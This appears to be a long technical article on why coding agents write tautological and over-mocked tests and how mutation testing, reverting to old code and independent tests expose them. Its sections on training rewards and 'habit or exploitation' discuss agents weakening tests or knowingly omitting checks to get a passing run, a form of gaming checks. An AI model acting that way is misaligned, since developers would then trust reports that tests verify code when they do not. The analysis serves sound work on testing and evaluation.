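The main limits of the 2026 experiment are its small models and short tasks. A stronger model might detect more often that the code contradicts the description. If a large model in a real repository caught as many faults with the code in view as without it, copying would no longer be a good general explanation.

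### Why code and tests from one model fail together

A test compares the program's output with an expected value chosen by the test's author. It misses a fault if both are the same wrong answer. Let A be the event that the code gives a wrong answer on the test's input, and B the event that the expected value is the same wrong answer. The chance of missing the fault is P(B | A).

If a separate tester forgets earlier refunds one time in ten, independently of the programmer, then P(B | A) is 0.1 and the test catches nine out of ten such bugs. If the test's author copies the value from the code, P(B | A) is 1. Most arrangements fall in between, and a classic experiment shows that even carefully separating people doesn't make their mistakes independent.

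Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) studied a way to make critical software safer. In this method, several teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The calculations behind the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

In one experiment, twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran each program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

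Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. About half of all the faults involved at least two programs.

More than one student made the same kind of geometry mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these students handled only one of those cases. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even without talking to each other. Supporters of the voting method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some critics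 of misdescribing it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents, using the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Joint failures occurred across different languages and across different agent systems, and Ron and colleagues traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

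The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts, and the agents' programs less than four times as often. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable because the failure rates differed, but they give no reason to think that agents using different models share more mistakes than people do. Diversity also helped in practice, since a single agent-written program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131.

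An agent that tests its own code is in a worse position than either group. The same model reads the requirement for both the code and the tests, so wording that misled it once may well mislead it again. It can also see whichever it wrote first while writing the other, whereas the students could not see each other's programs. If the code and tests disagree, it can edit one until they match.

The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each of these matters. Hiding the code raised the share of faults the models detected from 14% to only 25%. Some of the remaining misses probably reflect shared misreadings. Others must come from tests that never used an input that would expose the fault, since the researchers had selected faults that few tests catch.

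Joint failures overstate the danger for tests in one respect. In these experiments, two programs counted as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers. But if a test's expected value and the code's output are wrong in different ways, the test still fails, and somebody can investigate.

### A mock may be the only way to a passing run

Agents often run in a sandbox, a closed environment without the production database, the company's secret keys or, in many cases, the internet. A test that contacts a real payment service can't pass there. The agent can mock the service, write a fake, or leave the test failing, and a mock takes the fewest lines. Human developers also tend to mock dependencies that are awkward to use in tests, as Spadini and colleagues found for databases and web services.

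Code can be hard to test even when no service is missing. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) includes a manual inspection of 168 tests written by CoverUp, a tool that generates tests for lines the existing suite never runs. Over-mocking appeared where the code interacted with complex framework objects, which take many steps to build. Some of the invalid tests replaced real modules with fake ones.

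Limited access can't be the only reason, though. Hora and Robbes describe an early study that asked GPT-4o which dependencies to mock in one software system. The model often chose to mock more than the developers had. Kent Beck's complaint about needless mocks suggests the same.

The explanation also covers only some bad tests. A missing database explains why an agent would mock the ledger, but not why it would replace `refund` itself, paste a copy of `refund` into the test file, or expect 50 when the correct answer is 20.

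To test whether agents mock services mainly because they lack access to them, researchers could give the same agent the same task twice, once in a bare sandbox and once with a working test database and payment server. If the number of mocks hardly changed, lack of access would not be the main cause.

### Agents imitate the tests they learned from

Models learn to write tests from public code, where mocks are common, so a model may add a mock because tests for that kind of class usually have one, whether or not this class needs it. It may also follow the tests already in the project, which could explain why the frequency of agent-written mocks varies widely between projects. But the sandbox explanation fits that variation equally well, because projects that talk to many outside services need more mocks anyway.

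Imitating human code also has benefits. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* replaced developers' descriptive names, such as the test name `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, with names like `test0` and `var0`, and the models' accuracy in judging assertions fell by as much as 15 points. So models infer intent from the conventions in human code, even when they can also see the implementation.

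Simple imitation doesn't explain why agents mock more than the people they learned from, as GPT-4o did in that one system and as agents do in busy repositories. It also doesn't easily explain tests that replace the function they are supposed to check, since Spadini and colleagues found no test file that mocked the class it was meant to test. Agents may have learned to write such tests from documentation, since some of the official examples for Python's mocking library test only the mock. This is a guess, because no study has traced agents' tests to those examples.

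A fair experiment would give an agent two versions of one repository, identical except that the existing tests use mocks in one and fakes in the other. If the agent's new tests matched the existing ones in each version, imitation would explain a good part of the mocking. If the agent used mocks equally often in both, its training data or some other cause would be a more likely explanation.

### Training may reward all of these

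Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The effect on the tests a model writes depends on how its attempts are scored.

If the score depends on tests that the model can edit, all four edits in the refund table earn the same reward. Training would then reinforce whichever edit the model finds most easily, which is unlikely to be the correction to the code. If the score comes from hidden tests, changing the test's expected result from 20 to 50 earns nothing because the code is still wrong. But a careful test earns nothing extra either, unless it leads the model to write better code. Training with hidden tests therefore neither encourages nor discourages empty tests.

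Rewarding coverage would favour tests that run many lines over tests that check results. Banik and colleagues cite research in which coverage was only weakly related to how many faults a test suite found. In mature test suites, the share of code that tests ran exceeded the share they checked by up to 51 percentage points.

All of this is inferred from how rewards work. Direct evidence would come from measuring, for example, how often a model weakens a failing test on the same tasks before and after one stage of training. Developers are best placed to measure this and could publish the results in training papers or in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

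Comparisons between finished models are weak evidence about the effect of rewards. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote test files, while MiniMax M2 wrote them on 98.6% of the issues with the same prompt and tools. A gap that large must come from how their developers built the models, and rewards are one possible cause. But the models also differ in size and training data, and these figures measure how often the models wrote tests, not how much the tests checked.

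### Do the tests help the agent?

Even weak tests would have some value if writing them clearly improved agents' code. Chen and colleagues checked whether it does by changing the prompt. They told two models that had written few or a moderate number of test files to write at least one for every issue, and told two that had written many to write none. Each of the 500 issues counted as solved if the agent's code passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

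| Model | Instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in the number of issues solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had previously missed and missed 27 it had solved, which shows how much results vary between runs. Kimi K2 Thinking saved a lot because it read about half as much text for each issue.

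The tests may still have a modest benefit. Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer issues, though the confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek went from writing test files to writing none, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28, but those issues are not a random sample. The experiment also removed only new test files, so the agents could still run the project's existing tests and short commands of their own.

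*REAgent* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a system that works from explicit requirements. A test was correct if it reproduced the reported bug and then passed on the official fix. Between 23% and 46% of the system's tests were correct, compared with 13% of tests that a model wrote without guidance. Despite these low rates, the tests improved the system's results. The two findings are compatible if tests help mainly when they contain information from the requirements that is missing from the code.

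Agents also seem to use their test files to find out what their code does, much as a programmer uses a debugger. In the test files of every model that Chen and colleagues analysed, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions by roughly three to one or more. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 prints and 5 assertions on the issues it solved. Most of the prints showed a function's result, an intermediate value or a field of an object.

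Printing values is a sensible way to work on an unfamiliar code base, and a print statement shouldn't be judged as a badly written assertion. If the agent later turns the file into a permanent test by pasting the printed value into an assertion, though, the result is a mirror test. More than half of the assertions in these files compared a result with an exact expected value, but Chen and colleagues didn't trace where those values came from.

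### Habit or exploitation

These explanations suggest two broad possibilities. Agents may write weak tests out of habit or for lack of means, following familiar patterns, basing their tests on the code and mocking what they can't reach. Or they may weaken tests because doing so produces a pass, even when they could have written sound ones. Better tools and clearer requirements should fix the first problem, but an agent that exploits the pass signal may find a way around whatever check replaces it.

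Much of the evidence fits both readings:

| Observation | Habit or limited means | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Exactly once" becomes "at least once" after a failure | The agent makes a small edit that fits the error message | The looser check is an easy way to pass |
| The expected value repeats the bug | The agent takes the code for the specification | The right value would make the test fail |
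| The agent mocks a database | It has no database | A real database might expose an error |
| More time brings more passing suites but no closer match to the reference | The agent gets no feedback on what its tests check | Only the pass counts |

Two results fit habit better. The models in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues copied the faulty code's behaviour although they had nothing to gain from a passing test. And in the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, the agents' own test files had no effect on the score, yet they still contained few assertions. (A model could have picked up the habit during training, when a pass did count, and carried it over.)

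One finding offers some evidence that agents exploit the pass signal. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), agents translated test suites from C++ to Rust or wrote new ones. In 103 runs, or 15.3%, the agent either left relevant source files unread or knowingly omitted something it could have tested. Some of the finished suites passed while preserving an error in the code. Ignorance doesn't explain the knowing omissions, but the figure also counts unread files, and an agent might skip a test to save effort rather than to get a pass. On present evidence, habit and copying explain most tautological and over-mocked tests without assuming exploitation.

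Researchers can learn more from a test's edit history than from its final version. Suppose an agent's test expects 50 where the requirement gives 20. If the first draft already had 50, the agent probably copied the value or misread the requirement. If the first draft had 20 and the agent changed it after a failed run, the agent replaced a correct value with a wrong one. Both histories leave the same file in the repository, so researchers who examine only commits can't tell them apart.

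A follow-up experiment could test whether agents loosen checks out of habit or to get a passing result. Researchers would give an agent the refund function with a written requirement, a working ledger and gateway for tests, and permission to finish with a failing test as long as it reports the bug. Half the runs would use correct code, and half would use code that ignores earlier refunds. The agent couldn't edit the code in either case. An agent that loosens checks out of habit should do so about equally often in both halves, while one that does it to get a passing result should do it mainly in the half with the bug, where a correct test fails. Researchers would need to count loosened checks separately from wrong expected values, because copying expected values from the code also produces wrong ones only when the code is wrong.

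## How to find empty tests by breaking the code

A sound test fails when the code is wrong, so the most direct way to find an empty test is to break the code and see whether the test still passes. The table lists seven checks, from least to most effort, with the bad refund tests each one exposes. Replacing the function's body, going back to the old code, and mutation testing all run the tests on broken code. The text search and the coverage check show whether a test reaches the real code, and the two checks that take the most effort add real dependencies or new tests.

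| Check | Cost | What it exposes | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for patches of the code under test | Seconds | The test that replaces `refund` | Everything else |
| Confirm that the real code runs | One test run | Also the test of a pasted copy | Tests that run the code without checking it |
| Replace the function's body | One test run per function | Also the test with the planted balance | Tests that notice a missing call but not a wrong one |
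| Run the new tests on the old code | One test run | Also the call-only test and the loose check, if the change fixed a bug they ignore | Faults unrelated to the change |
| Mutation testing | Up to one test run per mutant | The same tests, with no need for an old version | Mirror tests |
| Replace mocks with real dependencies | A working test environment | Tests that rely on a wrong mock | Weak assertions |
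| Run independently written tests | A second set of tests | Bugs that a mirror test repeats | Misreadings that both authors share |

### Checks that need one test run or none

A text search finds most patches aimed at the code under test:

```
grep -rnE "patch|setattr" tests/ | grep refund
```

This prints every line that contains both a replacement and `refund`. It misses a patch split across two lines. In JavaScript, `jest.mock("./shop")` replaces a whole module without naming the function, so the search term has to be the module instead. Each match also needs to be read, because a test may patch one function to check another, as the MLflow test did.

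To confirm that the real code runs, run one test alone and measure coverage:

```
pytest tests/test_shop.py::test_refund_leaves_20 --cov=shop --cov-report=term-missing
```

If the report lists the whole body of `refund` as missing, the test never ran it. Running the whole suite at once can hide this, because another test could cover the same lines. Agents often don't measure coverage. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* examined 675 runs in which OpenAI's Codex wrote tests and found no attempt to measure it in 376 (55.7%).

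The next check keeps the function's name and arguments but removes its body:

```python
def refund(order_id, amount, gateway, ledger):
    return None
```

Any refund test that still passes after the refund function's body is replaced is suspect, but the choice of replacement matters. With `raise NotImplementedError`, the test with the planted balance looks sound because it fails, but it fails only because of the crash. With `return None`, the same test passes, which exposes it as empty. Using `return 20` exposes a test that checks only the returned number for a refund of 50. No single constant can satisfy both that test and one that expects 0 after a refund of 70.

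For Java, Descartes, an extension of the mutation tool PIT, automates this check to find pseudo-tested methods. It empties methods that return nothing and makes others return null, an empty array or a fixed constant, as listed in Descartes' *Mutation operators*. An optional operator makes a method return its own argument, so the body of `refund` would become `return amount`.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* used the same idea to measure how common such tests are, which the studies of mocks in public commits could not do. The researchers deleted the human tests from 240 open-source projects, asked three agents to write new ones, and then replaced the function bodies with stubs that did nothing useful. These are the shares of tests that still passed:

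| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 10.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| C++ | 14.5% | 14.8% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| Rust | 15.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| All projects | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

On average the agents did about as well as people. The paired difference was half a percentage point in the agents' favour, with a confidence interval from 3.6 points better to 2.6 points worse.

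These rates only approximate the share of tautological tests. Some sound tests pass on a stub, such as one that checks that looking up an unknown order returns `None`. The measure also counts the refund test that checks only for calls as a good test, because it fails on a stub, which makes no calls. The agents were also testing existing code that passed all its human-written tests, so they had fewer bugs to copy into their tests than they would with their own new code.

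### Running the new tests on the old code

When a change fixes a bug, the version from before the fix is a ready-made faulty program. Suppose the old `refund` ignored earlier refunds, and the agent's latest commit contains both the fix and some tests. Git can bring back the old file for a moment:

```
git checkout HEAD~1 -- shop.py
pytest tests/test_shop.py
git checkout HEAD -- shop.py
```

At least one new test should fail on the old code. The sound test of a 50 refund fails because the old code returns 50 instead of 20. The call-only test and the loose check pass on both versions, so neither is evidence that the bug is gone.

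The reason for a failure also matters. If the commit introduced `refund`, every test that imports it will fail on the old code, even an empty one. A test for a refactoring should pass on both versions, so passing on the old code doesn't show that it is empty.

Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, applied this check to individual tests, reverting the code that came with each one to see whether the test failed. Some tests came from Extractor, a reverse-engineering tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch over several weeks, deciding for itself when to add most of the tests. The rest came from Django and pandas, whose tests are mainly human work. The share of tests that failed, as they should, was 96.6% for Extractor, 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for pandas.

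Most of the tests that survived had an assertion or an input that didn't distinguish the old behaviour from the new. In one Extractor commit, the agent replaced a broad rule for recognising a data structure with a more precise one. The sample in the test satisfied both rules, so the test passed with either one. An input that only the new rule classified correctly would have fixed the test.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, replayed successful bug fixes by 18 models and found that the agents wrote most of their tests after the fix. Few of those tests have a record of failing without the fix and passing with it, so a reviewer usually has to run them both ways.

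### Six mutants of `refund`

Old code supplies one fault at most. Mutation testing supplies many, by making one small change at a time and running the tests on each mutant. Here are six changes to `refund`:

| Mutant | Change | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | `amount > left` becomes `amount >= left` | Refuses a refund of everything left |
| M2 | `left = order.paid` | Ignores earlier refunds |
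| M3 | No call to `ledger.record` | Forgets this refund |
| M4 | `gateway.send(order.card, order.paid)` | Sends back the full payment |
| M5 | `return left` | Reports the balance from before the refund |
| M6 | No limit check | Refunds any amount |

Four sets of tests face these mutants. The first is the test that patches `refund`. The second is the test that checks only that `send` and `record` each received one call. The third adds one more test to the second:

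```python
def test_refund_of_1000_is_refused():
    with pytest.raises(RefundTooLarge):
        refund("A1", 1000, Mock(), mock_ledger())
```

The last set contains the three sound tests, which refund 50, 70 and 71 when 70 is left. The final column lists the tests that kill each mutant.

| Mutant | Patches `refund` | Both calls happened | Both calls, and 1,000 refused | Three sound tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
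| M1 | survives | survives | survives | killed by 70 |
| M2 | survives | survives | survives | killed by 50, 70, 71 |
| M3 | survives | **killed** | **killed** | killed by 50, 70 |
| M4 | survives | survives | survives | killed by 50, 70 |
| M5 | survives | survives | survives | killed by 50, 70 |
| M6 | survives | survives | **killed** | killed by 71 |
| Mutation score | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
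| Lines of the body that run | 0% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The third and fourth sets both have 100% line coverage, but one kills a third of the mutants and the other kills them all. The test with the refused refund of 1,000 runs the `raise`, the only line that the call-only test missed. It checks very little else, because 1,000 is over the limit whether the code computes that limit as 70 or 100, and whether it uses `>` or `>=`. A refund of 71 also runs the `raise`, and it catches M2 as well.

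A reviewer learns more from the list of surviving mutants than from the score, because the list shows what to add to the tests. M1 survives because no test in the third set refunds exactly 70, and M5 survives because none of them checks the returned number.

A score for the whole suite can also hide an empty test. A suite with the three sound tests and the one that patches `refund` still kills 6 of 6 mutants. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, Claude Code's suites had the highest average mutation score, 81.8% against 62.5% for the human suites, but also the highest share of tests that passed on stubs. Claude Code wrote an average of 299 tests per project, compared with 47 for Codex, so it had plenty of good tests to make up for the empty ones. Running each test separately against the mutants reveals the empty ones, because they kill none.

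A test may be worth keeping even if other tests kill all the same mutants. The tests of 70 and 71 together kill all six mutants, but only the test of 50 catches a version that sends `left` to the gateway instead of `amount`. That version passes the other two tests because the two values are equal when the refund is exactly 70. The six mutants are a small sample of possible faults, and a sample that included this one would have shown that the test of 50 was needed.

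### What counts as a good score

Tests in real projects rarely come close to killing every mutant. Leith mutated the lines that each test's own commit had changed, and the individual tests killed 53.2% of the mutants in Extractor, 48.0% in Django and 45.0% in pandas. These are mostly the same tests that nearly always failed on the old code. A single test usually checks one behaviour of the changed lines, while the mutants alter all of those lines.

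Leith also warns that mutation scores have no validated absolute scale. According to earlier research that Leith cites, larger suites kill more mutants and find more real bugs, but among suites of equal size, killing more mutants is only weakly linked to finding more real bugs. Comparing the scores of two suites for the same code makes more sense than requiring a score of, say, 80% everywhere.

Goel and colleagues made such a comparison for agents' bug fixes. They used mutmut, a mutation tool for Python, to create 1,962 mutants of the fixed code in 271 tasks. The agents' added tests killed 68.1% of the mutants, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests for each task. So these agents' tests were far from empty, but the sample contains only successful fixes, and failed fixes may well come with worse tests.

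### Tools, and the mutants they leave out

Leith names mutmut and Cosmic Ray as the two most actively maintained mutation tools for Python. *Testuary* (2026) uses Cosmic Ray to show an agent which mutants survived. StrykerJS does mutation testing for JavaScript, and PIT does it for Java.

Running `pip install mutmut` and then `mutmut run` is enough to start on a typical Python project, and `mutmut browse` shows the surviving mutants. `mutmut apply` writes a mutant into the source file, so it's safer to commit the file first. Mutmut runs on Linux and macOS, and on Windows only through the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

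The tools don't all make the same mutants. PIT documents a default set and several optional ones, and Stryker's *supported mutators* lists those for JavaScript. If `refund` were written in Java or JavaScript, they would produce the six mutants as follows:

| Mutant | PIT (Java) | StrykerJS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | By default | Yes |
| M2 | Optional; by default the minus becomes a plus | The minus becomes a plus |
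| M3 | By default, if `record` returns nothing | No; it empties whole blocks, not single calls |
| M4 | No; an optional operator sends a negative amount | No |
| M5 | Optional; by default the minus becomes a plus | The minus becomes a plus |
| M6 | Optional | Yes |

The gap at M4 matters for over-mocked tests because so many of their assertions check calls. Ning and colleagues found that PIT and Cosmic Ray don't specifically target calls to dependencies, and that ordinary assertions on results often caught the mutants these tools made. So for MockBench they used a language model to plant faults in the calls themselves, including dropped calls like M3 and altered arguments like M4. A reviewer can do the same for a payment function in a few minutes, by hand or with an agent.

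mutmut has a trap for heavily mocked suites. By default it mutates only functions that the tests call, and an option narrows this to lines that the tests cover. If the patched test were the only test of `refund`, the real function would never run, and no surviving mutants of it would lower the score. A low count of mutants for an important function is therefore worth a look.

### Mutants that no test can kill

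Suppose somebody adds a shortcut at the end of `refund`:

```python
    if amount == left:
        return 0
    return left - amount
```

A tool then changes the condition to `False`. The shortcut never runs, but the last line still returns 0 when the two values are equal, so the mutant behaves like the original for every order and amount. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant, and it survives every test.

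Equivalent mutants lower the score unfairly. If the three sound tests kill the six earlier mutants and this one survives, the raw score is 6 of 7, or 86%, though no better suite exists. The fair calculation leaves equivalent mutants out:

> mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because that would mean deciding whether any two programs behave the same. But many equivalent mutants follow simple patterns. Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues looked for such patterns in Java in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (2024). One of them gives an example in a UW PLSE post about the paper, *equivalent mutant suppression in java programs* (2025). In a check for an empty string, changing `length() == 0` to `length() <= 0` makes no difference, because a string's length is never negative.

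The researchers examined 1,992 mutants by hand and turned the patterns they found into ten groups of rules. On 19 Java projects, the rules removed 8,776 equivalent mutants in 1.3 hours. The best earlier method, which optimises the original and the mutant and checks whether the results are identical, found 2,124 in 2,938 hours. The rules are part of the mutation tool Major, and not all of them apply to PIT, though PIT has some filters of its own.

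A person still has to judge the remaining survivors. An agent asked to kill an equivalent mutant can't do it with a legitimate test, and may write a contorted one instead. Calling a mutant equivalent can also be an excuse for leaving a hard-to-kill mutant alone, so anyone who does so should be able to explain why no input makes the two versions behave differently, as with the shortcut above.

### Keeping the running time down

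The time mutation testing takes is roughly the number of mutants multiplied by the time to run the relevant tests. Running a 20-second suite on 3,000 mutants takes about 17 hours on one processor. If only one function has changed, and it has 30 mutants and one second of tests that use it, the run takes half a minute. Most teams would therefore want to mutate only the code an agent has just changed.

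The command `mutmut run "my_module.my_function*"` limits a run to one function, and on later runs mutmut retests only functions whose source has changed. In StrykerJS, `--mutate src/app.js:5-7` mutates only lines 5 to 7. StrykerJS also has an incremental mode that reuses old results where it can. The example in Stryker's *Incremental* reuses results for 3,731 of 3,965 mutants and runs only the other 234.

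If an agent loosens an old test without changing the code, a run that mutates only changed lines creates no mutants, so it can't reveal the weaker test. StrykerJS avoids this in incremental mode by reusing a "killed" result only if the test that killed the mutant still exists and hasn't changed. But it doesn't detect changes in other files, such as a new version of a library, and with some test runners it can't identify which tests changed. Stryker's *announcing incremental mode* therefore recommends an occasional full run.

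Sampling mutants also saves time. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* used at most 120 per project. A random sample of 120 gives a score within about nine percentage points of the full result, which is accurate enough to spot a suite that checks almost nothing.

### Strict call checks score well and break easily

A mutation score rewards a test for failing on faulty code and takes nothing off for failing on correct code. It can therefore make a brittle test look excellent. The following test attaches both mocks to one parent, so that it can check every call in sequence:

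```python
def test_refund_makes_exactly_these_calls():
    parent = Mock()
    parent.ledger.read.return_value = Order(card="card-7", paid=100, refunded=30)
    assert refund("A1", 70, parent.gateway, parent.ledger) == 0
    assert parent.mock_calls == [
        call.ledger.read("A1"),
        call.gateway.send("card-7", 70),
        call.ledger.record("A1", 70),
    ]
```

It kills M1 to M5 on its own, and only M6 survives. It also catches a version that writes to the ledger before paying, which all three sound tests miss.

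Suppose somebody moves the limit calculation into a helper function that reads the order itself. The code then reads the ledger twice instead of once, and every customer still gets the right refund. The three sound tests pass, but the strict test fails. It also fails if somebody writes `ledger.record(order_id, amount=amount)`, because a plain `Mock` treats a named argument as different from a positional one.

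The order of payment and recording is worth checking here, while the number of reads is not. Dropping the reads keeps the useful part:

```python
    changes = [c for c in parent.mock_calls if c[0] != "ledger.read"]
    assert changes == [call.gateway.send("card-7", 70), call.ledger.record("A1", 70)]
```

This still kills M1 to M5 and catches the early ledger entry, and it passes with the helper function. Autospec with `assert_called_once_with` would handle the named argument, though that method doesn't check call order.

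A team that uses mutation scores as a target should also run its tests on a few rewrites of the code that don't change its behavior. Otherwise, an agent told to raise the score can do so by asserting every call the code makes. Any test that fails on one of these rewrites needs a reason to be that strict.

### Replacing the mocks with real dependencies

All the mutants so far changed `refund`. The mocks in an over-mocked test can also behave differently from the dependencies they replace. Mutating `refund` won't reveal this, because the tests use the same mocks each time.

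The over-mocked tax test from the beginning is the simplest case. It stubs `add_tax` to return 120 and expects a total of 120. Without the stub, the real `add_tax` returns 100.2 because it mistakenly adds the rate to the price. The test then fails and exposes the bug without a new assertion.

For `refund`, the real dependencies would be a ledger in a test database and the payment provider's test service, if the provider has one. Running the tests against them would reveal a call to a method that exists only in the mock, arguments in the wrong order, or a declined payment that returns a status instead of raising an exception.

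Assertions about calls don't work on a real object, since it keeps no record of them. Python's `Mock(wraps=real_gateway)` records each call and passes it on to the real object, so the assertions still work. If the test sets a return value on the mock, the mock returns that value instead of calling the real object, so those lines have to be removed too.

Some tests will fail because of missing data or a slow connection, and somebody has to separate these failures from real faults. Few teams would do this for every run, so a nightly run of the tests that touch money or stored data is more realistic. This still doesn't fix weak assertions. The test that only checks for one call to `send` will pass even if a real refund is for the wrong amount.

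### A mirror test can score 6 of 6

Suppose the agent wrote `if amount >= left` in the first place, so that customers can never get back everything they are owed. It then wrote the sound test of a 50 refund and this mirror test:

```python
def test_refund_of_70_is_refused():
    ledger, gateway = one_order()
    with pytest.raises(RefundTooLarge):
        refund("A1", 70, gateway, ledger)
```

Both tests pass on the faulty code. Apply the same six changes to it, with M1 now turning `>=` into `>`:

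| Mutant of the faulty code | Result |
| --- | --- |
| M1, which is now **the correct program** | killed by the mirror test |
| M2, M3, M4 and M5 | killed by the test of 50 |
| M6 | killed by the mirror test |

The suite scores 6 of 6 even though the code is wrong. One of the six mutants is the corrected code, and the suite's failure on it counts as a caught fault. This mutant is realistic, because PIT and StrykerJS both routinely change `>=` to `>`.

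The error becomes visible only when somebody checks the expected value against the requirement, which is to refuse refunds *larger* than what is left. A refund of 70 is not larger than the 70 left, so the test should expect a payment of 70 and a balance of 0. Running more mutants wouldn't reveal the error, because mutation testing treats the current code as correct. Running the tests on older code wouldn't reliably reveal it either, because a mirror test fails on any version that behaves differently from the current code.

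To apply the same remedy to a whole function, an independent author writes tests from the requirement without seeing the code or the existing tests, and somebody then runs the new tests on the code. A careful author who reads "larger than" will try exactly 70. If that test fails, the code, the test or the requirement is wrong, and a person can decide which.

Independent tests also have gaps. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write test suites from specifications, and the suites had low mutation scores. In one experiment, the researchers checked whether unclear specifications were keeping a model from adding tests, but the score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Scores stayed low even when agents could run the finished program. In one task, a requirement mattered only when the program received two files, and one agent's tests never supplied more than one.

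Independent tests therefore work better alongside the agent's own tests than in place of them. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the benchmark's tests missed 22.9% of the mutants, and the agents' tests caught 102 of these, about a fifth. Together the two sets caught 82.3% of the mutants, more than either alone.

### Automated detectors

Breaking the code takes time, so a tool that spots empty tests just by reading them would be useful. Precision (the share of flagged tests that are bad) and recall (the share of bad tests that are flagged) measure how well such a tool works. Nobody seems to have published both figures for a detector aimed specifically at tautological or over-mocked tests.

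Static rules take fewer resources than other kinds of check. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, lists 16 rules for weak tests. They flag tests with no assertions, assertions such as `assert X or True`, and tests that write the file they later compare with. One rule flags assertions inside a loop if the test doesn't first check that there is something to loop over. This rule would catch the rotten green test of `find_refunds`.

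The listed rules would do poorly on the bad refund tests, because none of the rules concerns mocks and most of those tests contain an exact comparison. Read literally, the rule against tests with no `assert` statement would flag the call-only test, because `assert_called_once()` is a method call. But it would also flag a good test that ends in `assert_called_once_with("card-7", 50)`.

Language models can review tests too. *Evaluating LLMs Effectiveness in Detecting and Correcting Test Smells* (2025) measured how often models recognised common test smells. LLaMA found every test with an empty body. It found only 23.7% of the Python tests that contained conditions, while GPT-4 found 67.5% and Gemini 85.0%. These models are old now, and both smells are visible in the test's text, whereas a mirror test looks fine until the reader works out the right answer.

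Leith also used AI reviewers to look for problems closer to the ones discussed here. The reviewers scored each test's design on seven scales and considered, among other things, whether the test depends on incidental details of the code. A person then checked every test that the reviewers rated as critically flawed. That check can catch false alarms but not bad tests that the reviewers missed, so it can't measure recall.

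A detector must also raise very few false alarms to be useful on a large suite. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tests are empty, close to the rates measured with stubs. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound tests produces 135 warnings, 45 of them mistaken. A reviewer can easily check a warning by naming a fault that the test would miss, putting that fault into the code, and running the test.

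## How to get better tests from a coding agent

A team can address most of the causes of empty tests, but asking the agent to test more carefully achieves little. It makes sense to start with the test environment, which a team sets up once, and to leave mutation testing until last, because it takes time on every change. Researchers have measured the effects of only some of these steps. The rest are based on a few developers' experience or on what is known about how agents go wrong.

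### Give the agent something real to test against

An agent that can't reach a database will usually mock it, so the first step is to supply dependencies that run in the agent's sandbox. For the refund code, the team would put `InMemoryLedger` and `RecordingGateway` in a shared file, `tests/fakes.py`, and add a disposable database for the contract tests that compare the fake ledger with the real one.

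The agent also has to know how to build the project's real objects. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) describes IntTestGen, called MocklessTester in an earlier version, a test generator that uses a project's own classes instead of mocks. In one example, a test for a class that writes XML has to create three other objects before it can create the writer, and then set a name before it starts writing. A model given only the class invented a method for creating the writer and didn't set the name. A mock would have accepted that, but the real object raises an error.

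IntTestGen therefore searches the project for code that already builds each dependency and gives the model those examples. It also checks the model's repairs against a list of the classes and methods that exist and a record of which call orders work. Xu and colleagues compared it with EvoSuite and with PANTA, another generator based on a language model, on 130 classes from 14 established Java projects:

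| | IntTestGen | PANTA | EvoSuite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line coverage | 88.8% | 68.8% | 61.5% |
| Mutation score | 52.0% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| Lines run in other classes, per project | 1,197 | 819 | 699 |

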